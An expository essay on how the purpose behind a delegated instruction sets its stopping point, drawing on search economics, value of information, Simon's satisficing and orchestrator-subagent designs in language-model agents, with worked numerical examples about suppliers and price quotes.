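# How the purpose of an instruction determines when to stop working on it

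## Instructions, purposes and the question of when to stop

Anyone doing a task for someone else has to decide when it is finished. Sometimes the wording of the request makes this clear, as with "close the door", but there is nearly always more searching, checking or comparing to do. How far to take such work depends on what the other person wants the result for, which whoever is doing the work may not know. This problem is familiar in offices and armies, and it now arises in software too, because programs built on language models delegate parts of their work to other programs, often with only a few lines of instruction.

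Suppose a manager at a manufacturing company tells an agent, meaning a person or program that acts on another's behalf, to "list the firms that supply part P". The company already buys P from one firm, so if the manager wants to learn whether a second supplier exists, one new name is enough. If she wants to buy P cheaply, each name is useful only as a source of another quote, and the agent should stop when another quote is unlikely to save more than it costs to get. If P is defective and the company has to recall it, a list that omits even one of twenty suppliers leaves faulty parts in use and may defeat the purpose.

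The manager uses the same words each time, but the right amount of work ranges from a few minutes to perhaps several weeks, and only the purpose distinguishes the cases. The thesis is that the stopping point of a delegated task depends on the larger task it serves, so an agent that knows what to do but not why often cannot tell when more effort has stopped being useful. This problem comes from missing knowledge and has little to do with willingness. A diligent agent that doesn't know what the list is for often has the same problem, and its diligence makes things worse if the manager only wanted to know whether a second supplier exists.

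Linguists have studied a similar problem with questions. A tourist in town for a day who asks where to find coffee wants one nearby place, whereas a food blogger reviewing the local coffee scene wants all of them. Linguists call the short answer "mention-some" and the full list "mention-all". Van Rooy argues in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions* that the questioner's decision problem determines which answer she wants. Her decision problem consists of the actions she is choosing among, how probable she thinks each state of the world is, and how much she values the result of each action in each state. On this account, information is valuable to her only if it changes what she will do. The manager who only needs to know that a second supplier exists will act the same way whether she gets one name or seven, but in a recall each further name is another firm to contact.

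Moyer and Syrett (2018), in *Contextual, Lexical and Structural Factors Licensing Mention-Some Embedded Questions*, tested the idea with ordinary speakers. They recruited 114 people online and excluded five. The rest read short stories in which a character asks a "where" question and several people answer, and then picked out who knew the answer. In one story, health inspectors are tracing contaminated oysters that five restaurants have bought. One inspector names all five, and another names only the restaurant with the largest order. In another story, a newcomer to Minneapolis wants to try the local coffee shops. Although the questions had the same grammatical form throughout, participants accepted complete lists more often in stories like the oyster one and the single best answer more often in stories like the coffee one.

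The oyster story is almost the same as the recall of part P, so the finding is welcome, but it is weaker than it looks because the stories differ in how much is at stake as well as in what the asker wants. Moyer and Syrett concede that the two can vary separately, for instance under time pressure. Their participants also judged other people's answers and didn't have to decide when to stop a search. Still, people who know the situation do seem to work out from it how long the list needs to be, whereas the agent in the supplier example has only the request.

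### The terms

An *instruction* is a statement of what the agent should do. The *purpose* is what someone will use the result for, and a *rationale* is a statement of that purpose which the agent receives with the instruction. "List the firms that supply part P, because we have to recall it" contains a rationale. Without the "because" clause, it is a *bare instruction*. A bare instruction still has a purpose, since the manager who gives it knows what she wants the list for even when the agent does not.

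The recall is the *parent task*, the larger task for whose sake the manager wants the list. Having the list is a *subgoal*: a goal that someone adopts because reaching it helps with the parent task. The worth of a subgoal is therefore borrowed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), makes this exact with a standard formula from decision theory. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of how good the outcome is times how probable the action makes it:

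$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o \mid a)$$

His example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The utility function contains no entry for penicillin. The drug has value only because it makes her survival more likely, and it would lose that value if it turned out to cause pneumonia. The list of suppliers likewise has value only through the outcomes it makes more likely. An agent with a bare instruction knows which action the manager wants but not which outcomes she cares about, so it cannot specify *U*.

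### What a stopping point is not

The *stopping point* is the point after which further work no longer adds enough to the parent task to justify the effort. Finding it requires estimating both the effort and what it would add, and people who assign work often specify something simpler instead.

One substitute is a *completion condition*, a stated test of whether the instructed work is done, such as "at least five firms" or "every firm in the trade directory". It is attractive because anyone can check it. But a recall team that asks for at least five firms may get a list that passes the test and is useless for the recall. A manager who sets the same condition but only wants to know whether a second supplier exists gets four more names than necessary.

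A *budget* is a limit on effort, such as a number of hours, steps or dollars. It is the most that someone is willing to allow, and she may well set it before anyone knows how hard the search will be. Ten hours can run out just before the agent would have found the missing firm. The agent can also find the answer with most of the hours left, and if it keeps working to use them up, it has mistaken the limit for an amount it must use.

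Deadlines are easier to confuse with stopping points, because a deadline often partly reflects the purpose. If the recall notice goes out on Friday, a list that arrives on Monday is useless. But a deadline only sets the latest time at which the work is still useful. An agent with a week left still has to decide whether to spend the whole week on the task or only the next twenty minutes.

Someone who knows the purpose of an instruction can choose a test, a cap or a date that falls close to the stopping point, but the agent who receives the instruction cannot check whether they did.

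### Stopping too early, too late, or not at all

Two of the errors an agent can make are stopping too early, as when it gives the recall team nineteen of the twenty suppliers, and stopping too late, as when it brings forty names to a manager who needed one. Stopping too late is easier to notice, because the manager can at least see that the list is long, while the recall team cannot tell from its list that a supplier is missing.

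The remaining error is to carry on after the purpose has lapsed. Suppose the manager wanted a cheaper source of P, and halfway through the search the engineers redesign the product so that it no longer contains P. From then on the search is useless, whether the agent has found two firms or thirty. The agent won't discover this by searching more carefully, because the trade directories it is using don't report the engineers' redesign.

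The computer scientist Peter Stone's lecture slides on teamwork give a definition from the theory of intention that covers this case. An agent with a "persistent goal" to achieve *p* relative to some further condition *q* keeps the goal until *p* is true, *p* is impossible, or *q* is false. For the supplier search, *p* is "we have the list" and *q* is something like "we still need part P". An agent that has received only *p* can watch for success and for impossibility, but it cannot notice that *q* has failed, since nobody told it about *q*. The definition doesn't help with errors of amount, because it treats *p* as either achieved or not achieved, while a list of suppliers gets better by degrees with more work.

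Yudkowsky illustrates a lapsed purpose with a planned trip to the supermarket. You want chocolate, so you decide to drive to the supermarket, and you put your keys in your pocket because you need them to open the car door. Then you hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket, and you take the keys out again. Every step in the plan has lost its purpose at once, and you see this easily because you have the whole chain in your head. You still want chocolate, so in Yudkowsky's telling you phone for a chocolate pizza.

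Yudkowsky returned to the example in *Lost Purposes* (2007), noting that nobody who finds the shelf empty keeps opening and slamming the car door in the belief that it still needs opening. "I rarely notice people losing track of plans they devised themselves," he writes. The trouble starts when the steps pass through a large organisation, or several. An organisation that can measure door openings then pays someone for each one, and that person does not care whether the driver reaches the shop. Yudkowsky's real cases include a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and American schools that gave up science lessons to prepare for mandatory tests.

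This is one essayist's observation, and he offers no data on how often people lose track of their own plans. His cases also mix two kinds of loss, since he says that both information and incentive are lost at every link between an action and its consequence. The managers of the shoe factory surely knew what shoes are for, but they had no reason to act on it. An agent with a bare instruction may fully want to help and still lack the information. A smaller example in the same essay fits that situation better. A swordsman who learned to fight from someone else may not understand why he should parry at one moment and spring at another, so he may miss the exceptions to the rule. He would miss them because he learned the moves without all of the reasons for them, not because a bureaucracy had corrupted him.

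### Agents made of software

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when other software uses its output to trigger actions, such as running a search or editing a file, then feeds the results back in and repeats the cycle until the model produces a final answer. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents. A *subagent* carries out one of the parts, usually without seeing the rest of the task. Its *brief* is everything the orchestrator tells it about that part when handing it over.

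This arrangement exists because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Subagents*, says the limit is usually about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) and that benchmarks frequently show better results below 200,000. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding tool Codex, warns that logs and exploratory notes can bury useful information in the main conversation, and that performance declines as less relevant material accumulates. The orchestrator therefore gives long reading tasks to subagents and gets back summaries. A subagent that starts with an empty window also avoids the irrelevant material in the orchestrator's window. However, the purpose of the work is usually in the conversation that this subagent can't see; OpenAI advises keeping the main agent focused on "requirements, decisions,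 and final outputs".

A subagent may receive very little of what the orchestrator knows. In the programmers' toolkit from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an ordinary subagent gets its own standing instructions, the project's shared instruction file, descriptions of its tools, and the text the orchestrator writes for it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, it does not get the orchestrator's conversation, earlier search results, or standing instructions. For the subagent to know the reason for its task, the orchestrator usually has to write it down.

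Willison gives an example of a brief that left out the purpose. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to change how his website displays revisions by highlighting the individual characters that had changed in a darker red or green. Claude Code first started a subagent to explore the site's code. In the brief, it told the subagent to find the code behind the revision display, listed four kinds of file to look for, named three directories and several keywords, and asked it to "search thoroughly". It did not mention the darker colours. The omission did no harm. The subagent took a few seconds and returned all the details that Claude Code, the orchestrator, needed. Because the search was quick and the list of things to find was specific, it mattered little how the subagent interpreted "thoroughly", but that is not true of every task an orchestrator delegates.

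Not all subagents start this way. Anthropic also provides a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the conversation so far. Vaughan (2026), in *Detached Subagent Patterns for Codex CLI*, reports that Codex's built-in subagents inherit the parent's context, although a growing set of community tools runs them detached, each with its own context window. A subagent may also start subagents of its own, so a single request can grow into what Anthropic calls a "tree of agents", and Anthropic supplies a separate tool for jobs that need dozens or hundreds of agents. Yudkowsky's point about information applies to each handover in the tree, whatever one thinks about a program's incentives.

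Developers limit such trees with budgets. OpenAI lets them set a maximum running time for each worker in certain batch jobs, and Anthropic lets them cap the spending on a whole request and the number of turns a subagent may take. When a subagent reaches its turn limit, the software returns its output marked "partial", and the orchestrator can resume the subagent. Because the mark records only that the turns ran out, the output would be marked partial even if the subagent had already found one new supplier of part P and the manager had only wanted to know whether there was one.

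## How the value of a result to the parent task sets the stopping point

Economists have a standard rule for when to stop: carry on as long as the next unit of effort should bring in more than it costs. The unit might be another phone call or another hour of reading. What one more unit adds is its *marginal value*, and in delegated work the addition that matters is the one to the parent task. Let *V*(*t*) be what the result is worth to the parent task after *t* units of work, and let *c* be the cost of a unit. The agent should continue while

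$$\mathbb{E}[V(t+1)] - V(t) > c$$

where the E stands for an average over everything the next unit might turn up.

An agent looking for suppliers of part P can usually estimate *c* because it knows how long a call takes. With some experience, it can also guess how likely the next call is to produce a new name. But it can't work out *V*, the value of a new name in money saved or defective parts traced, from these estimates.

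### Three value curves

A graph can show how the value of the list to the manager changes with the number of new firms on it. If she wants to know whether a second supplier exists, the graph is a step. The first new name raises the value from zero to its maximum, and later names add nothing.

Weitzman (1979), *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studies a general version of this search. A searcher called Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. Each box costs something to open and holds an uncertain reward, and when she stops she keeps only the best reward she has found. If every box contains either nothing or the same prize, she should start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar and stop at her first success. She should also give up if no remaining box has an expected reward greater than the cost of opening it. Suppose finding a second supplier is worth 500 dollars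 to the manager and each enquiry costs 10. An enquiry then makes sense only if its chance of success is above 2 percent. So even when one name is enough, the agent needs to know about the 500 dollars to decide when to abandon a search that has found nothing.

If the manager wants a low price, each extra quote helps, but by less than the one before. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961), the paper that founded the economics of search, shows that when prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of *n* quotes averages 1/(*n* + 1). For prices between 100 and 200 dollars, a single quote averages 150, the best of two about 133, the best of three 125 and the best of four 120. The second quote therefore saves about 17 dollars on average, the third about 8 and the fourth 5.

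The recall is the all-or-nothing case. The curve stays at the bottom of the graph until the agent finds the last of the twenty suppliers, and then it jumps. A real recall is not strictly all-or-nothing, since reaching nineteen suppliers is better than reaching none.

"Diminishing returns", the usual explanation for stopping, applies only to the flattening curve, where each additional name adds less value than the one before. On the step, one name provides the whole return and later names add nothing. In the all-or-nothing case, the last of the twenty names is worth more than the other nineteen put together. Stigler is careful to specify a measure when he writes that more search brings diminishing returns "as measured by the expected reduction in the minimum asking price". The returns may look quite different with another measure.

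Suppose the agent working on the recall finds fifteen suppliers on Monday, four on Tuesday and one on Wednesday. Someone judging the search by names per day might end it on Tuesday night, but the recall won't work without the supplier found on Wednesday. Thursday's search may be useful even if it finds nobody, because the agent can't know that there are exactly twenty suppliers. If a missed supplier would cost the company a million dollars, and there is a 1 percent chance that another day's search would find one, that day is worth 10,000 dollars.

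The marginal rule also fails on the all-or-nothing curve if the agent applies it literally. With five suppliers on the list, a sixth adds nothing by itself, so an agent that looks one name ahead would stop. It has to consider whether any longer stretch of work would be worthwhile, which here means weighing the effort of finding all fifteen missing names against the value of a successful recall. In *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein (1994) proves that looking one small step ahead is optimal when the value of the result rises at a rate that never increases and each further moment of delay loses at least as much value as the one before. Under those conditions, once the next step is not worth taking, no later step will be either. An agent that doesn't know the purpose can't tell whether the conditions hold.

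### How many quotes to get

The search for a low price does meet these conditions, and it is simple enough to work out in full. Prices for P are again spread evenly between 100 and 200 dollars. Each quote costs 2 dollars' worth of effort, and sellers hold their prices while the agent asks others. Call the best price so far *p*. The next quote will beat it with probability (*p* − 100)/100, and when it does, the average improvement is half of *p* − 100. The expected saving on each unit the manager buys is therefore

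$$\frac{p-100}{100}\times\frac{p-100}{2}=\frac{(p-100)^2}{200}$$

If she is buying one unit, another quote stops being worth 2 dollars when *p* falls to 120. One quote in five is that low, so the search takes five quotes on average. If she is buying fifty, every dollar off the price saves her fifty dollars, so the agent should continue until 50(*p* − 100)²/200 falls to 2, which happens when *p* is about 102.8. Fewer than 3 percent of quotes are that low, so the search takes about 35 quotes on average. If she has cancelled the purchase, a lower price saves her nothing, so the agent should get no more quotes.

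| What the manager is doing | Accept a price of | Average number of quotes | Expected total cost, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying one unit | 120 or less | 5 | 120 dollars |
| Buying fifty units | 102.8 or less | about 35 | about 5,141 dollars |
| Nothing (purchase cancelled) | none | 0 | 0 |

The textbook section *13.5 Search* derives the general formula. For prices spread evenly between *a* and *b*, the buyer of one unit should accept anything at or below

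$$p^* = a + \sqrt{2c(b-a)}$$

and for a larger order one divides *c* by the number of units. As *c* approaches zero the buyer holds out for the lowest price on the market, although the text points out that in real searches delay may carry a cost of its own.

The rows of the table differ only in purpose; the sellers, their prices and the cost of asking are the same. An agent that guesses the wrong row wastes money. If it uses the cutoff for one unit when the order is for fifty, the manager spends about 5,510 dollars on average, some 370 more than she needed to. If it uses the cutoff for fifty to buy a single part, the total is about 172 dollars, more than the 152 it would have cost to accept the first quote.

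In Stigler's data, 27 Chicago dealers quoted an average of 2,436 dollars for the same model of Chevrolet in February 1959, with a standard deviation of 42 dollars. By his figures for a bell-shaped distribution, asking ten dealers instead of five lowers the best price by about 16 dollars on average. A family buying one car might reasonably skip the extra five visits, but a company buying a hundred would expect them to save it about 1,600 dollars.

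Stigler has the buyer fix the number of quotes in advance. In the example above, that means six quotes for one unit and 49 for fifty, with expected totals of about 126 and 5,198 dollars. An agent does better by deciding after each quote, because it can stop as soon as a price is low enough. Weitzman calls this cutoff a "reservation price" and shows that with identical boxes it stays the same however many are left. So even if only twenty firms make P, the agent buying fifty units should still accept only a price of 102.8 dollars or less until it has asked them all. More than half the time, it will ask all twenty without finding a price that low, and its search will look just like the recall team's from the outside.

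The agent may stop early in these searches because the manager will use only one of the prices it finds. In Weitzman's main example, a research department can develop either of two new production processes, alpha and omega. Alpha saves 100 or 55 with equal probability and costs 15 to develop. Omega saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and it costs 20 and takes twice as long. The department should develop omega first, even though alpha looks better by every ordinary standard, because both processes make the same product and the firm will use at most one. If omega succeeds, the department can skip alpha. If the firm could use both and add up the savings, each would be worth developing on its own merits, and success with omega would be no reason to stop. A department told to "investigate alpha and omega" could not tell whether the firm could use both or only one. Weitzman also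 warns that his rule "does not readily generalize" when its assumptions change, and a recall, where every name counts, is well outside them.

How long an agent should search can depend on purchases beyond the current order. Stigler notes that if sellers keep their prices from one period to the next, a search today also saves money on every later purchase. An agent asked to buy one unit should therefore search much harder if the company will need another every month for four years. In the earlier calculation, the manager could have just stated the quantity or told the agent to accept 120, but here the agent also needs to know something about the plans behind the order.

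Besides knowing the plans, the agent needs to know how widely prices vary, because the purpose determines how much a saving is worth but not how likely one is. Stigler concedes that a buyer in a wholly new market doesn't know this and so can't tell how much to search. Such a buyer has to learn the spread of prices while searching, a problem Stigler left to others.

### Information that cannot change a decision

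A quote is a piece of information, and the formula for its value is a special case of a more general one. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the general idea in 1966. To value a piece of information, compare how well you expect to do if you choose after learning it with how well you expect to do if you choose now:

$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a EU(a \mid \text{information})\Big] - \max_a EU(a)$$

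The lecture slides *Value-of-Information* conclude that free information cannot make you worse off, since you can always ignore it. They also conclude that information has no value if it could not change your decision. Van Rooy applies this second principle to questions.

In the price search, when the best price is 118 dollars, there is an 18 percent chance that the next quote will change which seller the manager buys from, and in that case it saves her 9 dollars on average. The quote is worth 0.18 × 9, or 1.62 dollars, which is less than the 2 dollars it costs. If she has already signed a contract at 118, another quote can't change this purchase, so it is worth nothing to her, however surprising it might be and however much the agent would learn about the market from it.

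A quote that comes too late for this year's contract has no value for that decision, but it may still be useful in next year's negotiations. If the manager is also preparing for those negotiations, an agent that knows only about the contract will stop too soon. Telling the agent about just one decision is therefore safe only if no other decision depends on the result.

### Thinking as a kind of effort

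An agent that already has all the quotes can still spend time comparing them. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied decision theory to the question of when a program should stop thinking and act, an approach they called rational metareasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their central concept, the *value of computation*, as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. At each moment, the program chooses between doing one of the available computations and stopping to act on its current beliefs. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), a summary of their book, lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that take more time than the gain is worth, and those that cannot make a difference.

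The words "and then continuing in the best way" matter because a check that can't change the choice by itself may still be worth making if it can lead to another. Suppose firm A offers P for 150 dollars in total, and firm B offers it for 140 plus two fees, each equally likely to be 0 or 20 dollars. B's expected total is 160, so A is ahead. Checking a fee takes effort worth 1 dollar, and one check alone never gives the agent a reason to switch, because even a zero fee lowers B's expected total only to 150, which ties with A. An agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore not check. But there is a one-in-four chance that both fees are zero, in which case B saves 10 dollars. If the agent checks the second fee only when the first is zero, checking saves 2.50 dollars on average and takes effort worth 1.50 on average.

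*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that looking one step ahead can make a program stop too early but never too late, because whenever the one-step rule favours another computation, the optimal rule does too. It also proves that the optimal policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The same reasoning applies to price quotes. With a first price of 150 dollars, perfect knowledge of the market could save the buyer of one unit at most 50 dollars, so at 2 dollars per quote she should expect to want no more than 25 further quotes. For fifty units the limit is 1,250, and for a cancelled purchase it is zero. These limits are far above the true averages, but anyone who knows what is at stake can calculate them before the search begins.

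*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies the same theory to language models. Three models wrote code for each of 50 programming tasks and then revised it ten times. Software tested each version and scored it from 0 to 1 based on whether it worked and how much time and memory it used. Most of the improvement came within the first three or four rounds, while the cost grew by about the same amount every round. The best policy is to stop when the expected gain in score, multiplied by a weight β, falls below the cost of another round.

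For one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, a round costs about one cent. If a full point of score is worth $1, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the score by at least 0.01. If a point is worth $100, because the code will run millions of times a day, an expected improvement of 0.0001 is enough. This calculation is simplified because it looks only one round ahead. Hammar and colleagues measured the costs and the rates of improvement but not β, which they describe as a setting that the user adapts to the use case. β plays the same role as the number of units in the price search, and it cannot be determined from data about the model or the code.

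*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) also separates the expected gain from more thinking from the value of that gain when comparing people with models. A person and a model might expect another minute's thought to improve accuracy by the same amount, yet value that improvement differently. The paper proposes an experiment that would randomly assign reasoning budgets to models to measure how the chance of a correct answer rises with computation. The experiment would not determine whether the extra computation is worthwhile, because that depends on what someone wants the answer for.

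An agent can approximate the stopping point without *V* by finding when more thinking no longer changes its choice. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, recorded which action an agent would take if its reasoning broke off at various points, and whether this matched its action after reasoning in full. They used these records to train a small program to stop the reasoning early. In a simulated online shop and a set of simulated science tasks, their agents succeeded more often than with most fixed limits on reasoning, and used less reasoning than agents that reasoned to the end. This method applies the principle that information is worthless if it cannot change the decision. But the program is trained only on whether two actions agree, not on how much a disagreement would matter. A 5 percent chance that more thought would change the choice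 may be negligible when buying a box of pencils but alarming when buying a medical device. The method also takes the fully reasoned action as the standard, whether or not that action serves the purpose well.

### Dividing time among modules

When several programs contribute to one result and share limited time, the stopping point for each also depends on the others. Zilberstein, partly in joint work with Russell, studied this problem for robots. His robots use *anytime algorithms*, which give better answers the longer they run. He describes each algorithm by a *performance profile*, a curve of expected answer quality against running time.

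One of his examples is an automatic repair system in which a diagnosis module finds the fault and a treatment module decides what to do about it. Say the quality of the diagnosis after *x* seconds is 1 − *e*^(−*x*), which climbs quickly at first and then creeps towards 1. The treatment module has a curve of the same shape, but it works at a speed of λ, where a higher λ means faster progress. The system has six seconds in total, and its overall quality is the sum of the two. The best division is the one at which an extra instant would add equally to either module:

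$$e^{-x} = \lambda e^{-\lambda(6-x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{6\lambda - \ln \lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the treatment module is slow, with λ = 0.5, diagnosis should stop after 2.46 seconds and leave the other 3.54 to treatment. If the treatment module is fast, with λ = 2, diagnosis should run for 3.77 seconds. The diagnosis module is identical in both systems, and its curve never stops rising, so even an engineer who knew the curve perfectly couldn't find the right running time from it alone. That time also depends on what else the system could do with those seconds.

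The best split of the six seconds also depends on the purpose, since adding the quality of the diagnosis to that of the treatment assumes that they matter equally. If the owner only wants to know what is wrong with the machine before selling it for scrap, treatment has no value and diagnosis should get all six seconds. In Zilberstein's framework, a utility function represents these priorities, and it is part of the problem description rather than something the programs work out. He also describes interrupting an algorithm when the consumer of its results considers them "good enough".

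For a robot in a changing world, the calculation includes predictions about the environment as well as the program's progress. Zilberstein's monitor compares the expected usefulness of the result now with its expected usefulness a moment later, allowing for what may have happened outside in the meantime. It can therefore stop work that no longer serves a purpose. If the owner's machine has just gone to the scrapyard, a better treatment plan has no value. The treatment module's own curve doesn't reflect this, but a monitor that has the information will stop the work even though the plan is still improving.

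A module may not need to know the purpose of its work if someone who does can monitor it and tell it when to stop. This works for what Zilberstein calls interruptible algorithms, which have a usable answer ready at any time, but not for contract algorithms, which must be given their total time in advance and may produce nothing useful if stopped early. For example, a search for suppliers can be interrupted because a partial list is still usable, but a half-finished negotiation with one of them may not be. Monitoring also takes effort, and whoever does it must be able to see how good the result is so far.

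Zilberstein reports that finding the best division for a large system is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes manageable if the system is a tree (each result feeds exactly one other module), each module takes only a few inputs, and better input always gives better output. Each parent can then plan from the profiles of its immediate children. This shortcut fails when two modules need the same result. If the purchasing and legal departments are both waiting for the list of suppliers, neither can decide how long the search should take based on its own needs alone.

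When a language model's reasoning and answer share one length limit, the model has to decide when to stop reasoning and start answering. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) shows that at the best split, the gain from one more token of reasoning equals the loss from one fewer token of answer. If accuracy stops improving once the answer has some minimum length available, the model should reserve that minimum and use the rest for reasoning. The minimum depends on what the reader needs, since a full list of suppliers takes many more words than a yes or no.

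Knowing what each part is worth helps only if the agent acts on it. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with one token budget for the whole exam and the aim of scoring as many points as possible. In one version, each problem showed a random value from 1 to 15 points. The correlation between a problem's points and the amount of reasoning it received was 0.00 on the 5-problem exams, 0.04 on the 10-problem exams and 0.11 on the 20-problem exams. Position mattered much more. The models mostly worked through the problems in order and used less reasoning on later ones, especially in longer exams. Asking them to plan their allocation spread the reasoning more evenly but did not direct it to the problems worth most. Five of the seven were fairly small open models and the other two were versions of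 DeepSeek-V4, so stronger models may do better.

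## Where a "good enough" threshold comes from

A manager asking for a list of suppliers is more likely to have an acceptable level in mind, such as a price under 120 dollars or delivery within a month, than a value curve. An agent that knows this *threshold* can stop at the first result that meets it, without knowing how much that result is worth. That makes thresholds attractive for delegated work, but someone still has to choose the level.

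### The aspiration level

The American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wanted to replace the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows all his options and can calculate which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations when a choice is at all complex, and he proposed that they simplify. In one of his examples, a man selling his house treats any offer of at least 15,000 dollars as satisfactory and any lower offer as unsatisfactory, so his scale of values has only two points. Simon called the boundary between them the *aspiration level*, a term he took from psychology.

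The aspiration level also determines when the search ends. When offers arrive one at a time, the seller takes the first that reaches the aspiration level. Similarly, a chess player who finds a forced mate doesn't worry about whether another move would also force mate. Simon tried this kind of search on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but by looking only for a clearly good line, he needed to consider fewer than 100.

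Simon named this procedure a year later, in a second paper. To *satisfice* is to take the first option that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of the research since then, the 1956 paper shows how an organism with very limited mental powers can keep itself alive by satisficing. The threshold comes from the organism's need for enough food to last until it finds more.

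Aspiration levels can change. Simon suggests, as a "vague principle", that the level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that nearly all dealers in an online used-car market set prices this way. A dealer starts high, holds the price for a fixed period, then cuts it, usually by an amount decided beforehand, and repeats this until the car sells. Dealers in crowded areas with many competitors wait less before each cut.

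The dealer can safely let the market move his price because he knows what he wants from the sale. An agent searching on someone else's behalf learns how hard the search is, but it can't infer from this what the other person needs. Suppose the manager asks for a supplier of part P that can deliver "soon enough". The agent looks for delivery within two weeks, finds nobody, and relaxes its standard to four. If her stock runs out in three weeks, a supplier that takes four will deliver too late. If two-week suppliers had been plentiful, the same principle would have led the agent to raise its standard to one week and spend more time looking for faster delivery than she needed.

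Simon notes that when a search fails, an organism can also look at more options instead of accepting less. The more it relies on this, the more persistent he calls it. He says one could define an "optimal degree of persistence" if the payoff and the cost of finding options could be measured on the same scale, but that people generally don't know these costs. For an agent given an instruction without its purpose, the unknown is usually the payoff.

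### Setting a threshold and using one

Simon writes that satisficing is close enough to optimising for practical purposes, "provided the minimum required pay-off can be set 'reasonably.'" In an appendix, he works out a reasonable minimum for the house. The seller should accept today's offer if it is higher than the average price he can expect by refusing it and choosing well from then on. He can find that price by working backwards from the last day.

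Suppose a seller gets one offer a day, with every price between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars equally likely, and must sell by the third day. On day three he has to take whatever he is offered, which averages 15,000, so on day two he should accept 15,000 or more. If he follows that rule, waiting until day two will bring him an average of 16,250, so on day one he should accept only 16,250 or more.

Once he has these numbers, the seller can give them to an estate agent who knows nothing about the market. Simon notes that the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the chances of later offers to set the price rationally, but only has to compare two numbers to use it. A threshold is convenient because the person applying it needs none of the knowledge that went into setting it.

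The figures also depend on the man's purpose, which is to get as much money as possible on average. Suppose instead that, with the same offers and deadline, he is selling his house to pay a debt of 17,000 dollars and will go bankrupt if he gets less. He should then refuse an offer of 16,500 on the first day. If he holds out for 17,000 on all three days, he has a 66 percent chance of being able to pay, compared with 58 percent if he follows the schedule above. An estate agent who knew only the schedule would accept the 16,500 and think the sale had gone well.

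A task may need several thresholds. In Simon's model, a person comparing jobs can have one aspiration level for salary and others for climate or prestige, and a job is satisfactory only if it reaches all of them. He doesn't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. But if the manager gives the agent levels for price, delivery time and failure rate, and it finds a firm that narrowly misses one and easily passes the others, the agent can't tell whether to report the firm or keep looking, because the level for failure rate, for example, might be a legal limit or a round number she made up.

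### Sharp enough to sew with

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon illustrate satisficing with a haystack full of needles. Someone who wants the sharpest needle has to compare all of them, while someone who wants one sharp enough to sew with can stop as soon as a needle goes through the cloth.

In this example, the words "to sew with" set the threshold. A person told only to find "a needle that is sharp enough" has no test to apply. Even "to sew with" may be too vague, since a needle that goes easily through cotton may not go through leather, and a surgeon closing a wound has different requirements.

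In ordinary language, "enough" usually depends on a purpose. "The water is warm enough to swim in" means it is at least as warm as it has to be for swimming. At 20 degrees Celsius, that is true for many people, but the same water is not warm enough to bathe a baby in. Speakers often leave the purpose out and ask, "Is it warm enough?" The listener can infer the purpose if the speaker is wearing a swimsuit or holding a baby, but someone who gets the question in a text message may have to ask.

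Unlike "good enough", a superlative sets a standard that doesn't depend on the purpose. "The warmest lake in the county" is the same lake whatever one wants to do there, and a search for "the sharpest needle" in a haystack is complete when the searcher has identified that needle. So an agent given an instruction without its purpose can find it easier to look for the best result than for a good enough one, at least in the sense that it knows what would count as success. But finding the best result may take much more searching than the purpose requires. For example, someone who only wants to sew on a button doesn't want anyone to go through the whole haystack for the sharpest needle.

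Scientists also judge theories by whether they are good enough for a given purpose. Artinger and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that the assumptions of a theory need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand". Friedman used this standard to defend the theory that people act as if they were optimising.

### Satisficing and the cost of search

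Economists and philosophers disagree about whether satisficing is a separate kind of rationality or just optimising with the cost of search included. The blog essay *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) gives the cost-based explanation that someone who insists on the optimal choice may spend more on gathering information than the whole decision is worth. On this account, the 120-dollar cutoff in the earlier price search is just a calculated aspiration level. The essay describes the explanation as obvious for choosing a restaurant, less so for choosing a university, and perhaps "flatly unpersuasive" where a life may depend on the choice. That last doubt isn't a strong objection, because the same calculation requires a much longer search when more is at stake.

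A hiring puzzle that Artinger and colleagues discuss shows how a satisficing rule can be optimal. Applicants for a job come in random order, and the interviewer must accept or reject each one on the spot. She can rank the ones she has seen but knows nothing about the rest. To have the best chance of hiring the best applicant, she should reject the first 37 percent, use the best of them as her threshold, and hire the next applicant who is better.

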